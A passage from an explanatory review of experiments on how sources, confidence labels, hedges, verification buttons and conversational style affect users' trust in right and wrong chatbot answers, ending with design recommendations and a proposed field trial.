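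Most people never opened the links. Of the 308 participants, 189 clicked on none and 45 clicked on at least one link in every answer that had links. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't. Even those who clicked were usually wrong, although the researchers had found the linked pages to be relevant and mostly accurate. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. Some participants said sources made an answer more credible, which could be a problem if a chatbot adds links that don't support its claims.

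Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions may not explain this difference, because they occurred in only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. No right answer had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions make people reject right answers.

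In a small preliminary study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people question ChatGPT freely, then repeat the tasks with suggested prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". People gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

### Confidence labels and a button for checking

Designers can also put the model's confidence beside the answer instead of in it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Depending on the group, the answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed, or nothing extra.

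People gave right answers an average accuracy rating of 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones 3.63. Answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62, so the marking affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Because the two effects were independent, accurate markings would roughly double the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers, but only to about 0.3 points. The type of marking made little difference.

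Those small effects may not carry over to behaviour, because Warren and colleagues measured opinions of a single picture. Participants could not click on a source and had no decision to make. The differences between types of indicator disappeared when the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, as one would expect, since a confidence label adds little once someone knows the truth.

The researchers had also interviewed eight people, mostly about designs like these. Most preferred a percentage to a label, but they disagreed about what it meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked, so she wouldn't need to. Someone who reads "85%" that way will check less than she should, even if the number is accurate.

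A chatbot's conversational style can also affect how much people trust it. In *Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar), 477 people tried what they believed was a new AI health assistant, which gave them false information in either a more or a less conversational style. People who got the more conversational version trusted it more. The researchers attribute this to a weaker sense among those participants that they were dealing with a machine that lacks human intuition. One example of the false information was the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to Penn State's account of the experiment, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

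Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had to press a button to check the information before they could continue, and a third group could press one if they wished. The rest had neither an icon nor a button. The icon alone did not reduce trust. People found the information less credible only if they pressed the button, which nearly half did when they had the choice. Those who chose to press it may already have been more sceptical, but that can't explain an effect among people who had to press it.

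Every answer in the experiment was wrong, so it can't show how the button would affect trust in right answers. A button that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful. But if the button leads to an accurate check, it should make people more likely to accept right answers as well as to reject wrong ones.

### What a warning costs

The earlier test of when doubt pays also applies to warnings. If a warning lowers acceptance of wrong answers by w points and of right answers by l points, it raises accuracy on yes-or-no questions only if the chatbot's error rate is above

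l / (w + l)

The first two rows of the table compare hedged with unhedged answers in the medical experiment. The last two compare hedged puzzle messages with those that had only a description.

| Hedge | Fewer wrong answers accepted (w) | Fewer right answers accepted (l) | Raises accuracy if the error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but…", at random | 8 points | 4 points | about 30% |
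| "It's unclear, but…", at random | 15 points | 12 points | about 43% |
| Placed using the correct answers | 21 points | 5 points | about 19% |
| Placed using the model's uncertainty | 7 points | 19 points | about 73% |

These thresholds are rough, since some of the differences behind them could be due to chance. The medical figures also look worse here than in the comparison between groups, where hedging didn't reduce acceptance of right answers overall. People who saw some hedged answers accepted unhedged right answers slightly more often than the control group did, which made up for their lower acceptance of hedged ones. The puzzle figures count every move that people didn't accept as rejected, although some people only wanted the AI to explain, which would have done little harm.

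Still, a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten falls below all four thresholds. Other kinds of warning can have the same drawback. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers.

If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold for the impersonal hedge falls to about 8%. A designer could therefore justify that hedge for questions about combining drugs but not about snake plants.

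A warning also does less harm if people respond by checking the answer instead of rejecting it, as they did with the coloured numbers in the car-choice experiment. The harm then depends on what they find, so a warning is safer with a good source beside it than on its own.

### What a designer could justify

This evidence gives designers good reason to put sources next to the claims they support and to quote the relevant passage. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed asked for such excerpts. Nobody in these experiments tested whether excerpts make people less likely to accept wrong answers, but they would at least help readers who don't open the source. Designers could also shorten explanations while keeping details that readers can compare with what they already know, such as the two population figures in the Brazil answer.

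There is much less support for attaching the same caution to every answer. A constant warning can't help people tell which answers are more reliable, and the Penn State icon did little by itself. Hedges that vary with the model's confidence are more promising, but designers should first test them on questions from the relevant subject and count how often they appear on wrong answers and on right ones. If a model's confidence doesn't predict its errors in nutrition, it shouldn't determine the wording of nutrition answers, even if it works well for trivia. Kim and colleagues likewise advise regulators against blanket rules on how chatbots express uncertainty until there is more research.

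The most useful test not yet done is a field trial with a current chatbot. A company could randomly assign consenting users to different wordings for several months, have experts grade a sample of the answers for accuracy without seeing the wording, and ask users what they did with the advice. It would need to report reliance on right and wrong answers separately, because overall reliance could fall whether users were rejecting wrong answers or right ones. The experiments so far lasted a single session, so they can't show whether people stop noticing hedges after seeing many of them.

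The trial should also record whether people stop using the chatbot. Participants in the medical experiment were less willing to use a system that kept saying it wasn't sure, and someone who switches to a more confident chatbot no longer benefits from the first one's warnings about uncertainty. The trial should include open questions too, because every question in these experiments had a definite answer. Nobody has tested whether the woman with the wine would accept "experts disagree" as an answer or keep asking until she got a yes.
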